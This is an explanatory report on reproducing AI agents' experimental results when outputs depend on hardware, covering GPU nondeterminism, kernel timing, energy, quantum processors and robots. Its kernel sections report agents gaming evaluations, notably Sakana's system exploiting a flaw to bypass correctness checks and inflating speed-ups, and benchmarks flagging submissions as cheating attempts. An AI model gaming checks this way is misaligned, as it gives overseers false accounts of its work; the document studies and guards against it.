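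On AIME 2024, which has just 30 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. The length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. With calculations in FP32, neither varied on this test. These figures combine the effects of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, so they don't show how much each contributed.

A checker should therefore compare scores rather than texts, and should base the tolerance on the size of the test. A single greedy run on 30 problems is a poor basis for any comparison. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with many runs. For the same model on AIME, the standard deviation between setups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs per setup and 0.4 points when they averaged 64.

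A change in the prompt can look like a hardware effect. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 contains the current date, so the prompt changes slightly each day. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make results on up to 37.6% of problems appear to differ between GPUs. A rerun usually happens on a later day than the original, so the checker should compare the exact prompts before attributing a difference to the hardware.

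Training can also produce different models from the same seed, even on one GPU. Some GPU kernels used in training add each piece of a sum as soon as it is ready, so the order of addition depends on which part of the GPU finishes first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of language models, gives this as a common reason why two training runs differ. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so a tiny rounding difference can grow over thousands of updates.

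### Can software remove the differences?

A *deterministic* GPU kernel always gives the same output for the same input. A *batch-invariant* kernel also gives each request the same result regardless of what else is in the batch, because it always splits up its sums the same way. Thinking Machines Lab ran the same prompt 1,000 times with batch-invariant kernels and got the same text every time.

The main drawback of dividing the work in a fixed way is lower speed, because no single division suits every batch size. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a kernel that never splits sums would leave much of the GPU idle when handling only one request. In one test from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a task took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Detent* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, took 1.36 to 2 times as long per step on five multi-GPU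 systems.

*BlockLock* (2026) found that keeping the batch the same shape added 5.4–6.9% to the running time of vLLM, another program for running language models, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. DeepSeek-V4's developers wrote their own deterministic, batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference, and describe the slowdown as minimal.

These methods usually don't produce the same results on different GPU models. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a calculation that repeats exactly on one GPU may give a different result on other hardware or with another version of PyTorch. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text quickly and then corrects it against a slower, deterministic calculation, but Cooper and colleagues point out that this also works only within one GPU generation.

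Cooper and colleagues wrote GPU kernels called ReproFuse to get the same results on different GPU generations. In these kernels, the order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices. They avoid tensor cores and calculate in FP32 on circuits that follow a common rounding standard. In seven test multiplications, the A100, L40S and H100 produced the same bits.

ReproFuse doesn't replace every part of the model, and the H100 still calculated *attention* (the step that combines information from different tokens) slightly differently. But across the 12 combinations of model and test in the table above, only one problem produced different texts. LayerCast, an earlier method by Yuan and colleagues, also calculates in FP32 but leaves the order of addition to Nvidia's library. With LayerCast, at most 0.51% of problems differed in any combination. Most of the improvement over BF16 therefore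 comes from the higher precision, and fixing the order of addition removes nearly all the remaining differences.

According to Yuan and colleagues, running a model entirely in FP32, a higher-precision format, doubles the memory and time it needs. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and ReproFuse is 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. ReproFuse was tested only on Nvidia GPUs, so it may not give the same results on other manufacturers' hardware.

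The agent must use these methods in the original experiment. If it used ordinary kernels, a checker can't recover the exact output by rerunning the experiment with these methods, because the rerun would add the numbers in a different order. An easier precaution is for the agent to record the GPU model, the number of GPUs, the batch size and the number format, so that the checker can match them.

### Experiments that need a cluster

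Large experiments often run on a shared cluster, where a program called a scheduler assigns processors, memory and time to each job. A container image can contain the scientific software, but the cluster has to supply these resources.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, tested whether agents could reproduce 85 claims from ten papers. Some claims were based on simulations of atoms, and others on machine learning models that predict material properties. An agent could use up to 96 processor cores for 72 hours, plus an A100 GPU for the machine learning claims.

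The best of the five agent setups, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, reproduced 53% of the claims, and the worst reproduced 23%. The evaluator, an AI model, reported a resource or execution failure in 14% to 40% of the runs, depending on the setup. This category overstates how often the hardware was the problem, because it includes software that would not install as well as running out of memory or time and errors in dividing a simulation among processors. Human experts agreed only moderately with the evaluator's labels for individual failures.

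More computing time won't always help. RECLAIM's agents left most of their allowance unused. On the papers with the largest allowance, 96 hours on an H100 GPU, they used 6.2% of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. But RECLAIM chose each allowance to suit the experiment. It contrasts this with the benchmark NatureBench, which gave every task four hours and attributed 24.4% of failed runs to too little time or budget.

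It can be hard to tell in advance how long a rerun will take. In RECLAIM, the estimate could be taken directly from only 20 of the 100 papers. An agent can easily prevent this problem by reporting the hardware and running time of each experiment.

### When a smaller rerun is still useful

If the checker's GPU has too little memory, the checker may still be able to run the experiment at full size. In training, the checker can often split a batch of 256 examples into eight groups of 32, process one group at a time, and add up the gradients before updating the model. This takes longer but, apart from rounding, gives the same update for most neural networks, so the rerun still tests the original experiment.

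If there isn't enough time to run the whole experiment, the checker has to choose what to cut. Some of the agents in the materials science study trained a model for as few as 50 passes through the data instead of 3,000. A low accuracy after 50 passes is weak evidence against the reported result, because the model may not have finished learning. In a physical simulation, it is usually better to run fewer cases at full resolution than every case at a coarse one, because a coarse resolution could change the answer.

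In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks that often require this kind of judgement. In each, an agent has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200 GPU to reproduce a figure from a paper. If the full experiment won't fit within those limits, the agent has to design the most faithful smaller version it can. An AI judge scores how closely the figures match and whether the smaller version tests what the paper describes. These scores don't measure how often smaller experiments agree with full-sized ones.

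A smaller rerun is most useful for testing a comparison with a large reported difference. Suppose an agent reports that its new training method beats an older one by four percentage points. The checker trains both on a tenth of the data, with three seeds each, and the new method wins by three points, while scores vary by about half a point between seeds. This is good evidence that the new method helps, though it doesn't confirm the four-point figure.

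If the advantage disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent's report may be wrong or the method may help only with more data. A smaller rerun also provides little evidence for or against a claim that depends on scale, such as the claim that a method works only in large models.

The agent can make a small rerun much more informative by submitting a small version of the experiment along with its own results for that version. The checker can then compare results at the same scale, and a clear mismatch counts against the submission. A match would still leave the full-sized result untested. If the result is a speed or energy measurement, a smaller GPU usually can't reproduce it.

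### Software that the agent can't hand over

A container image can hold a commercial program's files, but copying or using them requires a license, so three of the public tasks in *PAPERBENCHX* come without the software they need. The commercial simulators in the benchmark include Ansys HFSS, for antennas, and Ansys Lumerical, for photonics.

*GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on video game projects, avoids redistributing other people's code by using a script to download a fixed version of each project. But for 19 of the 110 tasks, the user has to copy a plugin from their own installation of Unreal Engine, a widely used game engine. *GameEngineBench* did not verify the starting state of those 19 tasks from end to end.

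A checker who can't get a licence can ask someone who has one to do the rerun. Or, if the agent saved the simulator's raw output, the checker can repeat the analysis that turned it into the reported number. This could reveal a mistake in the analysis, but the checker would have to trust that the output came from the simulation the agent described. Repeating the study in a free simulator such as Meep would also test the simulation, but it would be a reimplementation, so any disagreement could come from differences between the two programs.

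## How can results about speed, energy or a physical device be checked?

When an agent reports that its new code runs 25% faster, a checker can run the code in a clean container and confirm that it still gives the right answers, but the running time depends on the machine running the container. Energy use and measurements made with a quantum processor or a robot also depend on the hardware used.

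### Two true reports and a false claim

Suppose an agent rewrites a GPU program and times both versions on machine A. The old code takes 10.0 ms and the new code 8.0 ms, so the speed-up is 10.0/8.0 = 1.25. A checker runs the same two programs on machine B and gets 6.0 ms for the old code and 6.3 ms for the new. The ratio there is 6.0/6.3 = 0.95, so the new code is about 5% slower on machine B.

Both reports are true. The new code might read less data from memory and recalculate some values instead. That saves time on machine A, which has slow memory, but on machine B the extra calculation takes more time than it saves. The general claim that the new code is faster is therefore false.

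Comparing times from different machines makes the measured speed-up even less reliable. Dividing the old time on machine A by the new time on machine B gives a speed-up of 1.59, which you would not get on either machine alone.

A milder version of this problem arose in *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents at Amazon wrote GPU kernels for a public benchmark. The benchmark's GPU runs at a locked clock speed of 1,500 MHz, while Amazon's ran at up to 1,965 MHz. During the search, the agents' software compared kernel times measured on Amazon's GPUs with the benchmark's published baseline times, which made the kernels look too fast. The researchers knew this and corrected for it when they chose what to submit.

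The choice of baseline made a bigger difference. On Amazon's machines, the finished kernels were 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's own compiler, while the benchmark's figure for the same kernels was 4.47. Qu and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.19 to the clock and 2.11 to the compiler's code being slower than the benchmark's baseline. The product of these factors is about 2.5, which accounts for the whole gap.

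### What changes from one machine to the next

Speed and energy measurements depend on conditions that a container image doesn't capture. A GPU raises and lowers its clock speed depending on its temperature and power use. Other people's jobs may compete for the same memory or network, and a new driver may run the same program differently.

Even GPUs of the same model differ in performance. *PAL* (2024) describes measurements on five clusters, each with between 400 and 27,000 GPUs of one model. Performance varied significantly, and the slow GPUs stayed slow from day to day. Cooling explained only part of the variation. Manufacturing differences also affect how fast each chip can run within its power limit.

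*PACER* (2026) separates this variation between GPUs from variation over time on a single GPU. Earlier studies found little variation over time, but language models switch between heavy and light work so quickly that the GPU's power controls can't always keep up. A checker therefore can't remove all the variation by using the same GPU twice.

Energy use varies too. *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices for Training Deep Learning* (2025) measured the energy that small Nvidia computers needed for one pass through the training data. Across units of the same type and repeated passes, the energy varied by 5.5% to 8.8%, depending on the type. That would be enough to hide a 5% saving if the old code ran on one unit and the new code on another, though the paper calls the variation minimal.

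Faster code can use more energy if it draws more power, because energy is power multiplied by time. If the old code on machine A draws 300 watts for 10.0 ms, it uses 3.00 joules. If the new code draws 390 watts for 8.0 ms, it uses 3.12 joules, or 4% more. Many power sensors are too slow to measure a single run this short, so the checker has to run the code thousands of times and divide the total energy by the number of runs. The report should also specify whether the figure covers only the GPU or the whole machine.

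### What a timing report needs

The table shows what the agent in the invented example should report.

| What to report | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Device and settings | GPU model, driver version, locked clock speed, no other users | A checker can't set up a comparable machine |
| Warm-up | 10 untimed runs of each version | The first runs may include compiling code and loading data |
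| Repetitions | 50 timed runs of each version | One interruption can distort the result |
| Spread | Median 8.0 ms, with half the runs between 7.9 and 8.1 ms | A reader can't tell a small gain from noise |
| Baseline | The old code, alternating with the new on the same machine | A change in the machine can look like a speed-up |

Alternating runs of the old and new programs is easy to overlook. Imagine the two are equally fast, but runs take 10% longer once the GPU heats up. If the agent finishes all the new program's runs while the GPU is cool before starting the old one's, it will measure a false speed-up of 1.10. If it alternates between them, the heat affects both about equally.

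Much of the work on timing agents' code uses KernelBench, a set of tasks in which a language model has to speed up PyTorch programs. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), KernelBench originally averaged the times of several runs because they varied by less than 3%. The variation was sometimes larger in long agent sessions, so the paper uses the median, which a few interrupted runs barely affect. It also reserves a GPU for the measurements.

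Programs that finish very quickly are hard to time. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, explains that dozens of the original tasks took only microseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel could exceed the time it spent working. The developers enlarged the inputs so that these tasks take 1 to 15 ms on an H100 GPU. The running time of one simple operation rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms.

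The same article gives a way to spot impossible timings without running anything. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the BF16 number format, so the multiplication needs at least 0.14 ms. If an agent reports 0.05 ms, either the measurement is wrong or the code isn't doing the full multiplication. A time above this minimum can still be wrong.

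### GPU code written by agents

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI said that its agent system, the AI CUDA Engineer, could make common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outsiders who tested the code couldn't confirm this, and one user found that it was three times slower, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model*. The company then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). A rerun with the same evaluation code would probably have reproduced the false speed-ups.

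The company's revised study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports much smaller gains. On 200 KernelBench tasks, their system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13, or 1.49 when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. They also built a new benchmark that tests each kernel from several starting states and estimates its running time in more than one way.

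METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had also found problems with KernelBench. For *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), its researchers removed 45 of 250 tasks, often because an agent could have passed by reusing stored answers or because rounding errors could obscure the output. They switched to a standard timing tool and discarded 17 solutions it couldn't time properly, plus one that was implausibly fast. When they counted the tasks that agents had sped up, they ignored gains below 2%, which might have been noise.

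A correct measurement can still mislead if the baseline is slow. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models' kernels on an H200 GPU. Under the standard rules, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. The researchers then turned on a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication with little loss of accuracy, and added hidden tests to catch kernels that worked only on the usual kind of input. With both changes, the average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed. Rerunning the original comparison on similar hardware would only have confirmed the 1.43.

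Language models may still be able to write fast kernels despite these results. The models had five attempts at each task but couldn't test and revise their code. In BF16, where PyTorch already uses the GPU's fastest circuits, GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of 1.63 on the middle level of difficulty.

A faster kernel also may not make a whole program much faster. If a kernel accounts for 20% of a model's running time and becomes five times as fast, the speed-up of the whole model is

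1 / (0.8 + 0.2/5) = 1.19

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 47 model designs, tested five agents. Their kernels ran 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the standard ones when timed individually, but at most 1.25 times as fast inside complete models, where only 20% of the agents' best sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Claude Code did at least as well as an agent called KDA on individual kernels, but KDA scored three times as high on complete models.

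Average speed-ups also depend on the GPU and on the type of average. In *LLM4LLM* (2026), the kernel-writing system CUDA-L1 has an average speed-up on KernelBench of 3.55 on an A100 and 6.64 on an H100. LLM4LLM's own average falls from 22.2 on the A100 to 15.8 on the H100, but its geometric mean, which a few extreme results affect much less, is about 2.7 on both.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe the Nvidia benchmark that Amazon's agents entered. Its software locks the GPU's clock, clears the cache and runs each submission in a separate process. It scores a kernel by how close it comes to the hardware's physical limit:

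score = (baseline − limit) / ((kernel − limit) + (baseline − limit))

The score is calculated from three running times, those of the kernel, the baseline and the limit. A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit on machine A were 2.0 ms, the invented code would score 8/(6 + 8) = 0.57. Even with these precautions, the developers flagged 14.5% of their own agent's submissions as attempts to game the evaluation, so someone still has to check what the code does.

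### Faster model training

Gains in training speed can be very small. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *Aster* (2026) reports that an agent system cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. Two other AI systems had earlier made speed-ups of 0.9% and 1.3%.

Differences between GPUs could easily hide a gain of 1.6 seconds or make one appear where there is none. A checker should run the old and new scripts alternately, several times each, on the same eight GPUs. They should also confirm that the new script reliably reaches the required accuracy, because a script that saves time by stopping earlier might reach it with one random seed and miss it with another.

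The reliability of a speed result also depends on who runs the timer. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a version of this task in which outside software times the whole process from launch to exit, so an agent can't make its script look faster by moving work to before the timer starts.

### Quantum processors

A quantum processor's error rates drift over time, and its operators regularly recalibrate it. In *Instanton tunnelling as a verifiable benchmark for digital quantum simulation*, Hellstern and Maussner (2026) measured how much these changes affect one result. They simulated a particle passing through an energy barrier, a problem small enough for an ordinary computer to solve exactly, and repeated the experiment nine times on one IBM processor.

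Runs a few minutes apart agreed within the expected random error, but the averages of two sessions differed by 6.1%. Single-run results varied 6.8 times as much as expected from their error bars. Reusing the same qubits didn't solve the problem, because the result on one fixed set moved by 2.4 percentage points in 64 minutes. The average over all nine runs was very close to the exact answer, so repeating the experiment in different sessions was worthwhile.

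Many runs in one session can miss changes that appear over hours or days. In *Claim against Measurement*, Köster and Mauerer (2026) used another quantum processor to test a method that reduces errors by measuring at several noise levels and estimating the noise-free result. They did 30 runs every half hour. The method helped every time, but its measured effect size was 3.3 at one point and 11.3 twelve hours later. In a longer test, the processor's output settled at a different level after a 43-hour maintenance outage.

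The number of independent runs that *n* runs are really worth is approximately

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where *r* is the share of the variation that comes from when the runs took place. Over one weekend *r* was about 0.55, so 30 runs were worth only 1.8 independent ones.

A checker who can't use the processor may use a simulator instead. Köster and Mauerer did this for a 2024 study of the same error-reduction method, because IBM had retired both processors used in the study. The study also left out several settings, so Köster and Mauerer used common defaults for those. The simulator gave an effect size of 1.2 with a saved record of one processor's calibration, and 11.3 with a simpler model of the noise. They estimated the original effect at about 5.3, and could not tell which figure was closest to the truth.

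Rerunning an experiment on a simulator can show that the quantum program computes what the agent describes and how it would behave under a particular kind of noise, but not what the real processor did in the original run. If the agent saved the raw measurements, the checker can also rerun the analysis, as Hellstern and Maussner's test software does.

### Robots

Two robots of the same model can behave differently because of small differences in their motors, wheels or cameras. *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents* (2020) tested this with small self-driving robots called Duckiebots. One robot ran the same lane-following program nine times from the same starting conditions. The standard deviation was 1.3 cm for its position and 2.8 degrees for its heading. The variation was larger when three robots of the same model ran the program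 three times each.

The surroundings can change as well. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of programs that control robot arms, supplies containers that reproduce the control software, but the lighting varied and some objects wore out during the tests. Each task ran at only one robot station, so nobody knows whether the results would be the same at another station.

Comparing two robot programs fairly is like running a fair timing test. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which an evaluator tested two programs from the same ten starting positions, on two days, without knowing which program was which. A simulator could repeat such a test thousands of times and would reveal many programming errors, but it would leave out any friction, wear or camera fault that its designers hadn't modelled.

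### Choosing a remedy

There are several ways to check a hardware-dependent result, and none removes all doubt.

| Remedy | Cost | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Use the same model of machine | Low for a GPU that anyone can rent, high for a specialised robot | Individual units differ, so a small gain may not reappear |
| Use a shared reference machine | Somebody has to maintain it and protect it from cheating | The result may hold only on that machine and with its settings |
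| Supervise a test on the original device | The owner's time, and often a security agreement | The device may have changed, and others may behave differently |
| Repeat the test on several devices | Roughly proportional to the number of devices and sessions | Devices outside the sample may still differ |
| Narrow the claim | Almost nothing | The narrower claim may be less useful, and still needs checking |

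A checker can usually confirm a large speed-up on a common GPU using another machine of the same model. If an agent reports that its code is three times as fast, differences of a few per cent between machines don't matter. For a gain of 1% or 2%, the checker needs the original machine, or enough machines to show that the gain is consistent.

A shared reference machine is best for comparing many submissions, because everyone's code runs under the same conditions. Those conditions may be unusual, though. For example, locking a GPU's clock speed makes timings more consistent, but most people don't run their GPUs that way. Agents that optimise for one reference machine may also produce code that is slower on others.

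Supervised access is sometimes the only option for a rare device. The checker should choose when the test takes place and run the baseline in the same session, because a baseline can become misleading within a day. In *Noise-Aware Testing of NISQ Quantum Programs* (2026), a quantum processor drifted so much overnight that a comparison with the previous day's reference wrongly rejected all three correct runs of one program.

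Of these remedies, only testing on several devices directly supports a general claim. The number of devices matters as well as the number of runs, because a thousand runs on machine A would not have revealed the slowdown on machine B. If the agent has only machine A, it should report that the new code takes 8.0 ms instead of 10.0 ms on that machine, and leave open whether it is faster on others.
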